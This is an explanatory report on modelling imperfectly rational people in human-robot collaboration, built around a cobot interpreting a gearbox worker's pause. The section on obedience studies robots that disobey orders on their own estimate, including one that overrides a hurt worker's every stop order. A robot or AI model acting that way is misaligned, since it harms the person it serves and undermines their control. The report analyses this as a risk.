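Whether workers can be assumed to be honest also depends on how the robot behaves. If they discover that the robot stops urging them when they mention pain, but not when they say they want to rest, some will start to mention pain. Suppose that 60 per cent of workers who aren't in pain claim to be. Mentioning pain then raises the robot's estimate only from 51 to about 61 per cent, and a worker who really is hurt becomes harder to believe. Workers would have no reason to exaggerate if the robot accepted "I want to rest" as readily as "my wrist hurts".

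## How can a robot model people who are not fully rational?

A robot cannot infer from behaviour alone how often a worker is wrong, so its designer has to build in a theory of human error. The usual theory is noisy rationality, and its noise parameter, β, determines how much the robot can learn from a pause.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "wants to finish" and 0.1 to "needs rest". Carrying on is better for the worker than stopping by 2 in the first case and worse by 2 in the second. Under the noisily rational rule, a worker who needs rest is e^(2/β) times as likely to pause as one who wants to finish, so each pause divides the odds of "wants to finish" by that factor.

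| Robot's model | Each pause divides the odds by | "Wants to finish" after one pause | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 7.4 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| β = 4 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| "Needs rest" left out | – | 1 | 1 |

With β at 4, the robot needs four pauses to learn what it would learn from one pause with β at 1. The robot in the last row learns nothing at any value of β. After one pause, the first robot expects carrying on to be worth only 0.2 to the worker, while the second still expects a gain of 1.4. Even a small penalty for bothering people would therefore keep the first robot quiet.

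Noisy rationality remains a standard choice in research on assistance games. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, used it to model a simulated person who picks ingredients for a dish while a robot tries to work out which dish it is. As in most of this literature, the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so its four settings convert to 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. At 2, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted was still fluctuating after 500 steps. At 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs came to match its actual beliefs after about 260, 140 and 80 steps respectively.

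However, the robot estimated the person's preference better when β was 0.2 than when it was 0.1. Li and colleagues suggest that a nearly perfect chooser is less likely to do things the robot can learn from. Their simulated people made only the kind of error the robot expected, so real workers would be harder to learn from. The β values don't carry over to a workbench either, because β is in the same units as the rewards.

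### Plans that give way

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and temptation to random noise as causes of odd choices. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

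In the paper's example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive", because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The gearbox worker could be like Alice. Suppose finishing a batch at five o'clock is worth 12 and resting at four is worth 8, with delays measured in hours and k = 1. At noon, finishing feels worth 12/6 = 2 and resting feels worth 8/5 = 1.6, so the worker plans to finish. At four, finishing feels worth 12/2 = 6 and resting feels worth 8, so the worker stops.

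The temptation explanation works only if resting is worth between 6 and 10. Below 6 the worker would still finish, and above 10 they would have planned to rest from the start. Evans and colleagues found that temptation also fit only a narrow range of values in their own model. Without other information about the person, the model therefore rated mistaken beliefs and simple preferences as more likely than temptation.

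People judged much as the model did. When 71 volunteers explained one of the two walks with no background information, they mentioned false beliefs and preferences more than temptation. Another 120 volunteers, who had first seen the walker go to the café twice, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. A cobot should therefore have good evidence of what a worker prefers before it attributes a pause to temptation.

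With such evidence, the model can infer that a person prefers something other than their most frequent choice. In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. A model without temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54 per cent also chose the café as the walker's preference. The paper puts the margin of error at 7 points, so an even split is quite possible.

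False beliefs matter at least as much as temptation in explaining why a worker stops. A worker might plan at noon to finish a task, not knowing that their wrist will hurt by four. If the robot can explain abandoned plans only as giving in to temptation, it will treat the pause as a lapse in self-control.

### Caution about unlikely losses

People also depart from noisy rationality when they face risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. A noisily rational person would build the unstable tower at least half the time, whatever the value of β. The ten laboratory participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials.

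Kwon and colleagues explained this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In this model, people can value a reward less than proportionally as it grows, give extra weight to losses and overestimate small probabilities. If R points feel like R^0.8, for example, the certain 20 points feel like 11.0 and the one-in-five chance of 105 feels like 8.3, so people prefer the stable tower.

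The better prediction made the robot more useful. With the standard model, it often reached for the cup the person was about to take. With the risk model, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. They also found the robot more efficient, although their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

In a second study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late and cost them a smaller fine. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although accelerating was then the better choice on average. But when one option was much better than the other, people chose it in 93 per cent of trials, which suggests that a bias like this matters mainly when the decision is close.

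Suppose a worker with an aching wrist has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 12 by carrying on and a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 through injury. Carrying on is worth 11.4 − 10 = 1.4 on average, so a robot that goes by averages would favour it. If the worker gives losses double weight, carrying on is worth 11.4 − 20 = −8.6 to them, and they stop.

The model predicts this stop but doesn't establish that it is a mistake. Giving extra weight to a lasting injury may be a bias, or it may be a sensible attitude to one's right hand. The cup study has the same ambiguity, since someone who dislikes watching a tower collapse could reasonably give up one point to avoid it. Kwon and colleagues didn't need to resolve this ambiguity, because their robot used its predictions only to plan around people's choices. A cobot could likewise expect a cautious worker to pause and hold the housing ready. To argue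 the worker out of being cautious, it would also have to assume that the caution is an error.

The risk model also needs more information than the standard one, because the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. A robot can learn how often cups fall by watching them, but it can't easily learn how likely a particular person's wrist is to give out. The model's extra parameters can also fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

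### How many ways are there to carry on?

Noisy rationality can also mispredict an unbiased person because it counts similar options separately. If a person likes two routes equally, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a designer adds two more routes that are nearly identical to the one on the right, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although nothing about the left route has changed.

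Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this online in *LESS is More*. When people had one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another 37 people had one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. The noisily rational model predicted 23 per cent. The paper's alternative, LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options there are, so that three similar routes count as roughly one. It predicted 47.5 per cent, and the difference from the observed 41 per cent could easily be chance.

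The same fault affects how a robot interprets a pause. Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts with 0.9 on "wants to finish". A designer might list a single action called "carry on", or separate actions for picking up each gear, tool and screw. Stopping could likewise be one action or several, such as stretching, sitting down and stepping back. If all the versions of an action are equally good, the list changes what the robot learns:

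| Actions in the model | "Wants to finish" after one pause |
|---|---|
| One way to carry on, one way to stop | 0.55 |
| Ten ways to carry on, one way to stop | 0.22 |
| One way to carry on, ten ways to stop | 0.84 |

The length of the list, which a programmer may have chosen for convenience, matters about as much here as changing β from 1 to 4. If LESS treats the ten versions as alike, it gives 0.55 in all three cases.

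In one test, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The robot compared each demonstration with a sample of other movements the person could have made. In one task, when the samples held 100 movements or fewer, LESS gave steadier conclusions about a single demonstration than the standard model. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard model was steadier. LESS may therefore be better suited to a cobot that learns about one worker than to a cobot that learns an average from a whole shift of workers. Bobu and colleagues also note that similarity between movements depends on the features a designer gives the robot.

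### Habits, and standing still

The standard model treats a person's errors as independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot is sure that the person just wants to get to the office, the model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

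Their alternative applies the noisily rational rule to whole policies, or complete ways of behaving, instead of to individual actions or journeys. The robot assumes that a person is more likely to follow a policy that does better on average, but that someone with a slightly poor policy follows it consistently. After seeing the person take route A for four days, the robot gives most weight to policies that take route A and predicts the fifth day correctly.

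Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. In all three kitchens they tried, the noisily rational model predicted players' moves no better than chance. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as a program trained on many recordings of people playing, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. In simulations, a robot partner trained with the policy model cooperated better than one trained with the noisily rational model. Giving the robot trained with the policy model a memory of its partner's earlier moves made little difference.

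Most of the players' moves were "stay", which means doing nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these moves, the noisily rational model did better, although the policy model still beat it. Much of the noisily rational model's trouble was therefore with people standing still, which matters a good deal for modelling pauses.

Part of the reason may be that the game recorded about 400 moves a minute, or one every 0.15 seconds, so it counted a one-second hesitation as six or seven separate decisions to stay. If a cobot sampled its camera this often and treated each sample as a new choice with the same stakes as in the opening example, it would give "wants to finish" a probability of only about 1 per cent after two seconds of hesitation, even with β at 4. To avoid this, a designer has to scale the stakes to the time between samples or count the whole pause as one choice.

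A robot should also be careful about treating repetitions of a habit as independent evidence. Suppose a worker steps back after every fourth housing. If the robot treats five such pauses as independent and β is 4, its estimate of the probability that the worker wants to finish falls from 0.9 to 0.42. If the worker formed the habit once and has kept to it since, the five pauses may provide little more evidence than one, which would leave the estimate near 0.85.

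The policy model also does not show whether a habit is a mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan assumed they knew what players wanted, which is reasonable in a game that keeps score. But someone might take route A to work because it passes a good bakery, and the worker at the bench might step back after every fourth housing to prevent wrist pain.

### Pauses meant as messages

A person who knows that a robot is watching may choose actions partly to inform it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes a cook who wants soup while the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. If the robot expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe, it learns too little from her waiting and fails to make the soup. If it expects her to correct its mistakes, it infers that she wants soup, because a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach.

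The researchers calculated how often each kind of robot would help a simulated cook finish the right one of four dishes. β is converted here so that 0 means perfectly rational.

| β | Robot ignores the chance of a message | Robot allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

Allowing for messages helps a lot when people choose fairly reliably, and hardly at all when they are erratic. But the calculation assumes that the cook knows what the robot believes. Li and colleagues instead had the simulated person estimate the robot's beliefs from its past actions, and their robot learned the person's preferences better than one without this step.

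There can also be more than one consistent code. Fisac and colleagues point out that a blue button could mean "bring the blue object" or "bring the red one", as long as both sides agree. A worker and a cobot have never agreed on what stepping back means, so the worker might intend "give me a minute" and the robot might take it as "wrong part".

Workers often pause without meaning to tell the robot anything. A worker may step back because her wrist hurts, for example. If the robot assumes that every pause is a comment on its latest action, it may take the housing away and fetch another, even though the housing wasn't the problem. The designer should have the robot treat a message as one possible explanation for a pause, and give it more weight when the robot has just done something the worker might want to correct.

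### When a bias makes people easier to read

It is fair to ask whether all these models are worth the work of building them. *Human irrationality*, the source of the example of the overoptimistic person near a hole, compared perfect rationality with eight departures from it, including noise, impatience, pessimism and an illusion of control. The researchers simulated each kind of person because nobody can assign volunteers a bias or check what they truly want.

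When the robot modelled the bias correctly, every bias except one form of loss aversion could, at some strength, make people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a simulated traffic merge, the robot had to infer which of four sets of preferences a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the robot gave the right set a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than chance. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swung off the road to overtake, and that probability rose to about 50 per cent.

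A robot that treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. But in many cases it did much better than with the noisy model when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it correctly modelled a person as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

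Hong and Bhatia's worst cases don't contradict this, because they used errors chosen to do harm. At the gearbox bench, though, the robot usually doesn't know the type of bias. Impatience, caution, habit and a sore wrist can all produce the same pause, and only the sore wrist is a physical cause that a sensor might detect.

### Tiredness as noise or as a cost

People make more mistakes when they are tired, so a designer might let β rise during a shift. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a general method of this kind, in which β varies with the situation. This is an easy way to improve predictions of mistakes such as fumbled screws.

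It would be a poor way to interpret pauses, because the robot would learn least from them at the time of day when the worker was most likely to need them. Suppose β is 1 at two o'clock and 4 at four. In the opening example, the same pause would lower the probability of "wants to finish" to 0.55 at two but only to 0.85 at four.

Tiredness also changes what is good for the worker. Patel and Chernova's formalism already treats fatigue as part of a hidden state that affects a goal's value. A robot cannot observe this state but can estimate it, because fatigue builds up with work and falls with rest. The same state can also raise β for fine movements, so the model allows for fumbled screws without discounting pauses.

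In a simple version, a worker is either fresh or tired. Carrying on is better than stopping by 2 for a fresh worker and worse by 2 for a tired one. Each half-hour without a break gives a fresh worker a 20 per cent chance of becoming tired. The robot uses the time since the last break to estimate how likely the worker is to be tired, then updates that estimate when the worker pauses.

| Time since last break | Probability of "tired" before the pause | After it, β = 1 | After it, β = 4 |
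|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 2 hours | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

With β at 4, the robot would interpret a worker's pause after half an hour as a probable mistake and a pause after two hours as probable tiredness. It needs only a clock to tell them apart. The 20 per cent figure is invented, though, and the right one would vary with the job, the person and how they slept.

Sensors can improve a robot's estimate of a person's fatigue. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2018), in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, measured the electrical activity of people's muscles while they worked with a robot arm on tasks such as sawing and polishing. Estimated fatigue rose with effort and fell with rest. The robot first followed the person and learned the task, then took over more of the physical effort when the estimate reached a set level.

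This robot responds to tiredness by doing more of the work, which would suit a cobot that can lift and hold, but a designer still has to choose the level of tiredness at which it does so. Muscle signals also show little about boredom, worry or a headache, so a low reading is weak evidence that a worker has no reason to stop.

Mental tiredness may work differently from muscle fatigue. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues argue in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013) that the feeling of mental effort reflects the value of the other things a person could be doing. Attention can serve only a few purposes at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up others. On this account, a dull task feels harder as the alternatives become more attractive, even if no resource in the brain has been depleted.

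If so, the value of carrying on has a term that the robot can't see:

net value of carrying on = value of the next gearbox − value of the best other use of attention

A worker who remembers an unanswered message from their child's school may suddenly find the next gearbox tiresome. Nothing at the bench has changed, but the value of doing something else has risen, so stopping may be entirely reasonable. Psychologists dispute this account, and a feeling that tracks the value of alternatives can still misjudge it, as when someone reaches for their phone every five minutes. The account gives designers good reason to include alternatives to work in the model, but they shouldn't treat every loss of interest as wise.

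### How many odd-looking pauses are reasonable?

A robot whose model includes no hidden fatigue state, and no other reason to stop, would treat every pause as an error. The fresh-or-tired model gives a rough estimate of how often it would be wrong. Suppose a worker chooses once whether to pause or carry on at the end of each half-hour, for two hours, with no recovery. About 84 per cent of the pauses would come from tired workers, for whom stopping is better, if β is 1, and about 53 per cent if β is 4.

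So even if workers are quite erratic, roughly half of the "errors" in this example are sound decisions. The real share at any workbench could be higher or lower. Researchers can't measure it directly because they have no independent way to know what was best for each worker at each pause. Studies of rest breaks offer indirect evidence, because they measure how output, comfort and injuries change when people stop.

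Dababneh, Swanson and Shell (2001), in *Impact of added rest breaks on the productivity and well being of workers*, gave 30 workers at a meat-processing plant 36 extra minutes of rest a day. One schedule split this time into twelve three-minute breaks, and the other into four nine-minute breaks. Neither schedule reduced production. The nine-minute breaks reduced discomfort in the legs and feet, and the workers preferred them. If gearbox assembly is similar, a robot that counts every minute of a pause as lost output overestimates how much the pause reduces production.

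Injury records are also evidence for stopping. *Rest breaks and accident risk* (Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald, 2003) examined injuries at a car plant where people worked for about two hours between breaks. The risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. A fatigue model would predict this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that tiredness caused the injuries. It also makes a late pause look more sensible than an early one.

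The benefits of very short breaks are smaller. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined 22 samples, with more than 2,300 participants, from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more energetic and less tired afterwards, by about a third of a standard deviation on each measure. The average improvement in performance was about half that size and could have been chance, though longer breaks within this range helped performance more.

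These studies mostly concern planned breaks, whereas the gearbox worker stopped unprompted and may not come back until morning. A self-chosen pause could be better timed, since the worker can feel when it is needed, or it could be a response to boredom. The studies are more informative about the consequences of the robot's response than about the worker's reasons for stopping. If a nine-minute pause reduces output very little, a robot gains very little by correctly identifying the pause as a lapse. Urging on a tired worker near the end of a two-hour stretch, however, adds work at the time when injuries are most common.

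## Should the robot obey, ask, or act on its own reading?

Even a good model of tiredness gives a robot only a probability that the worker needs rest. The robot can then obey the worker's decision, act on its own estimate of what is best for the worker, or ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared the first two and found that a robot acting on its own estimate serves a fallible person better on average, provided its model of the person is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the person may be better off with a robot that obeys.

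### A long series of orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision. In Milli and colleagues' model, the person gives an order at every step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. As in any assistance game, only the person knows the reward function at the start. Every action has a set of features, such as how long it takes or how close it brings the arm to the person, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

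reward of an action = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

The robot can see the features, φ, but has to infer the weights, θ, from the person's orders. In this model, nothing the robot does at one step affects the next, which keeps the mathematics simple.

A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, by making its own choice:

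Δ = E[reward of the robot's choice − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying. The best possible robot averages each weight over the values it still considers possible, then takes the action that scores highest with those averages. Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative for this robot, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

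In one half of the proof, the person never makes a mistake. The latest order must then be the best action under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, and therefore under their average, so the robot obeys. In the other half, the person sometimes makes mistakes. Over many orders the robot still learns the true weights, and can then recognise the orders that don't fit them. In the long run it follows an order only when no other action would be better.

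The researchers simulated this with ten actions, ten features, random weights and a β of 2. The robot earned more reward than an obedient one, and it obeyed less and less as it learned. People who made more mistakes left the robot more to correct, so its eventual advantage was larger. But their orders were less informative, so the robot took longer to reach that advantage.

These results assume the true reward function is among those the robot considers. They also leave out any value people place on being obeyed, because the reward depends only on what the robot does.

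The simulated robot used a cruder method than the best possible one, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable, with no starting opinion about which weights were plausible. After a single order, it picks weights that make the order look right, if any exist. So if any robot that acts on estimated weights would obey a noisily rational person's first order, this one would too. By contrast, a gearbox robot that starts with a probability of 0.9 on "wants to finish" can overrule the first pause, because its starting belief outweighs the evidence.

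The cruder method is also robust to a wrong β, because rescaling all the weights leaves the best action unchanged. The theoretically best robot is not robust in this way, so a designer who doubts the model may reasonably prefer the cruder one.

### When the robot's model leaves out wrist pain

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot's model the wrong number of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order.

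Suppose, for example, that before each housing the worker tells the cobot either to present it or to stand still. Presenting the housing is worth 4 if the worker's wrist is fine and −4 if it hurts, which it does one time in five. Standing still is worth 0. With β at 2, the worker gives the wrong order about 12 per cent of the time, whether or not the wrist hurts.

| Robot | Average reward per housing | Autonomy advantage |
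|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 2.72 | 0 |
| Acts on its own estimate and can detect wrist pain | 3.20 | +0.48 |
| Acts on its own estimate, with no wrist pain in its model | 2.40 | −0.32 |

The worker orders the third robot to stand still before about 27 per cent of the housings, and the robot has no feature that could explain these orders. It concludes that presenting a housing is always worth about 2 to the worker and that the worker is rather erratic, and more experience will only make it surer of this. It therefore overrides every order to stand still, although the worker is in pain for about 65 per cent of them.

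An irrelevant feature does much less harm. Suppose the robot records the colour of each tray, and the worker happens to order a stop when a red one arrives. The robot may infer that the worker dislikes red trays and obey the next time as well. The inference is wrong, but it errs toward obedience, and after enough orders the robot will learn that colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

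At the workbench, though, a robot has to detect or estimate a feature as well as list it. The second robot did well because it could detect the pain. A robot that can't has to treat pain as a hidden state and estimate it, as in the model of fresh and tired workers.

### Can the robot tell that something is missing?

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether the robot's list of features is too short. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. It considers each order alone, as if it were the first, and works out what it would have done. It can choose whatever weights make the order look right, so it should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, the list is probably too short, and the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. This robot did better than one without the test when features were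 missing, and just as well when none were.

The test depends on having many actions and few features. Suppose the robot knows only about speed and has ten possible actions. The fastest is best if the worker likes speed, and the slowest is best if the worker dislikes it. No weight on speed makes any of the other eight best, so an order for one of them shows that the robot's model is missing something. But with nine features that vary at random, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked only the tenth feature would pass the test.

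The gearbox worker usually has two options, to carry on or to stop. If these differ in even one feature, some weight makes stopping the better choice, so the robot always passes the test and learns nothing about what it has left out. A designer could restrict the weights, for instance by assuming that nobody dislikes finished gearboxes. A stop might then contradict every permitted set of weights, and the robot would keep obeying. More kinds of order, such as "slower", "lower" or "give me the next gear first", would also help, because each gives the robot another chance to find that it can't explain what the worker wants.

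### When no explanation fits

A robot can also look for signs of a missing explanation continuously, not just during a trial period. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this with a small drone flying around a person on foot. They modelled the person as walking fairly directly to a known destination. Under that model, someone who walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect will look irrational.

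Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits rather than a fact about the person. (This paragraph uses the report's β, which is the inverse of theirs.) The drone considers about ten values of β, updates their probabilities with each movement, and gradually discounts older observations. When the person does something unexpected, high values become more probable. The drone's predictions of where the person will go then spread out, so it leaves the person more room.

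The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying around them. They compared the adaptive drone with one that always relied on its model and one that never did. When the model was complete, all three performed about equally well. When there was a spill missing from the model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance from people and arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to a destination that wasn't on its list, it kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner. Because the recorded people couldn't react to the drone, these comparisons don't show how people and drones would affect each other.

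This approach reverses how the robot interprets a pause when β is high. In the earlier gearbox example, a high β led the robot to discount the pause and urge the worker on. A robot that follows Fisac and colleagues would conclude from the same β that it doesn't understand the worker, and would hold back. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which conclusion the robot draws.

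*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a robot arm that learns what people want. For each candidate reward function, the robot estimates which β fits best. If the best β is high for all of them, none of the candidates explains what the person did. The paper suggests that a robot sharing a task with someone might then stop and ask, while a robot that does the task alone and is occasionally corrected could ignore the correction and carry on.

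A robot arm carrying a cup may be able to ignore a person's nudge acceptably, but a cobot that ignored a worker's pause would be overriding the worker just when it understood them least.

In one of the experiments, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. The robot's model included efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop as things people might care about. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right explanation. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't in the model, its confidence was low. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. A cobot could make a similar mistake with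 a worker who stops at four because their wrist tends to hurt late in the day, and infer that the worker prefers to leave then.

In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they corrected something the robot's model didn't include, a robot that estimated its own confidence learned fewer wrong lessons than one that didn't. Participants noticed this, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

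A single pause may not lower a robot's confidence much. Suppose a robot's only explanation is that carrying on is worth 12 to the worker, and that it considers β values of 1, 4 and 16 equally likely. If the worker pauses before the first housing, the probability of 16 rises from 33 to 87 per cent. If the worker pauses after finishing ten housings, the probability is only 19 per cent, because that run of work fits the lower values better. So the more housings the worker finishes before pausing, the more the pause looks like ordinary noise.

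Discounting older observations would reduce this problem. Adding more explanations wouldn't help, because a robot with enough of them can explain almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and say the robot would need many varied observations to overcome it. A worker with a sore wrist can't be expected to provide them. The method also can't distinguish a missing explanation from a wrong model of human error.

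### A stop as one clue among several

A robot can interpret a stop together with the person's other behaviour. Jeon and colleagues show how to combine different kinds of behaviour, such as a demonstration, a later correction and a press of the off switch. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot multiplies their probabilities, and it can use a different β for each kind.

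Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the worker wants to finish. With β at 4, a pause lowers this only to 0.85. But the worker has also been slowing down for half an hour, which is twice as likely if they need rest, and has rubbed their wrist, which is three times as likely. Together the three signs divide the odds by about 9.9, and the probability that the worker wants to finish drops to 0.48. If slowing down and rubbing are both effects of the same sore wrist, they aren't independent, and the robot should lower the probability by less. Counting them separately would make it too cautious here, though the same mistake with two related signs of good spirits would make it not cautious enough.

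Jeon and colleagues also describe how a robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. It would estimate how much it would learn from each kind and could weigh that against drawbacks such as the time it takes the person. In their experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons between two options were better for fine-tuning later. A worker who has just put down the driver won't want to demonstrate anything, so it would be better for the robot to ask for a quick comparison, such as finishing now or tomorrow.

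The most informative question may not be the most useful. The robot might learn a lot about a worker by asking which gear they like to seat first and still not know whether to leave them alone.

### What the worker believes about the robot

People also act on false beliefs about what a robot can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot would use the nearest leaves, which are poor, but the user also supplies a plan in which it fetches a ladder, climbs up and takes the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders.

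The robot can still learn from the plan. If it knows what the user thinks it can do, it can work out the result the user expected, and the user's real goal must be some part of that result. The goal may include the good leaves or the use of the ladder, so the robot has to find out which, with as few questions as possible.

The gearbox worker might likewise step back because they mistakenly think the cobot can seat the last gears by itself. The robot would see someone abandoning the batch, but the worker would expect to come back and find it finished. Mechergui and Sreedharan warn that simply asking users whether they are sure is bound to fail, because they will answer based on the same false belief. If the cobot asked this worker "Do you want to stop here?", they would honestly say yes.

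It would be more helpful to say, "I can't seat the gears, so these twelve will wait until you come back." This corrects the mistake and leaves the decision with the worker. But it is also very close to saying "There are twelve units left", which puts some pressure on a worker who already knows what the cobot can do. The robot should have some reason to suspect a misunderstanding before it says this.

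The main difficulty is that the robot has to estimate what the worker believes, and a new worker may have quite different ideas about a cobot from someone who has used it for a year. Li and colleagues' simulated person could estimate a robot's beliefs, so a robot may also be able to estimate a person's.

### Helping without working out what the worker wants

Some researchers try to avoid inferring goals altogether. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot should increase a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control their surroundings. For example, if the robot clears an obstacle out of someone's way, that person can get to more places, and the robot doesn't need to know where they want to go.

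*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures this control by how much a person's present action reveals about what happens later:

control = average of log[P(later state | action) / P(later state)]

Suppose the gearbox worker is equally likely to stop or carry on. If the robot leaves them alone, their choice determines whether they are working a minute later, which gives them 1 bit of control. If the robot's urging sends them back to work half the times they stop, their control falls to 0.31 bits. It would be zero if they ended up working whatever they chose. A robot that maximises this quantity has a reason not to urge, even if it doesn't know why the worker stopped. It also has a reason to leave the housing in a support, where the worker can return to it or ignore it.

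The paper measures control under the person's actual habits, because these are easier to observe than everything the person might do. The measure therefore gives little protection to options that people rarely use. A worker who stops at only 5 per cent of housings has 0.29 bits of control if the robot leaves them alone, and 0.12 if it urges them to continue. The robot loses much less by pressing this worker than by pressing one who stops half the time, although the worker who rarely stops may have a better reason for stopping.

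In simulations, a robot helped a person reach a goal by moving blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the 2024 method eventually did about as well as the 2020 method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than moving blocks at random.

The researchers also tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated human players instead of real people. In a cramped kitchen, the robot using the method scored 91, compared with 39 for a robot that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random. The reward-inferring robot did much worse than random, so beating it is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general.

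A theorem in the paper links greater control to a higher guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. It assumes that the person is noisily rational and can eventually reach every state, and that the robot looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that the person is equally likely to have any reward function over those states, which fits a factory worker poorly because they have come to do a particular job, such as building gearboxes. So although the method doesn't need a model of what the worker wants, this argument that it will help them relies on one.

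People sometimes want fewer options. The paper gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A robot that tried to keep their options open might obstruct them. Such a robot would also have a reason to refuse a worker who asks it to hold them to finishing the batch, because the worker is deliberately giving up some freedom.

### Urge, wait or ask?

Suppose a worker who has stepped back either wants to finish or needs rest. Urging them to continue helps a little in the first case and does serious harm in the second. Waiting delays a worker who wants to finish but has no downside if they need rest. Asking carries a penalty of 0.2 for the interruption, but then lets the robot choose the better of urging and waiting.

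| Response | Worker wants to finish | Worker needs rest |
|---|---|---|
| Urge | +1 | −10 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |
| Ask first | +0.8 | −0.2 |

If p is the probability that the worker wants to finish, the three responses are worth, on average:

- urge: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10
- wait: −p
- ask: p − 0.2

After one pause, p was 0.55 for the earlier robot with β = 1 and 0.85 for the one with β = 4.

| Belief that the worker wants to finish | Urge | Wait | Ask |
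|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −3.95 | −0.55 | +0.35 |
| 0.85 | −0.65 | −0.85 | +0.65 |

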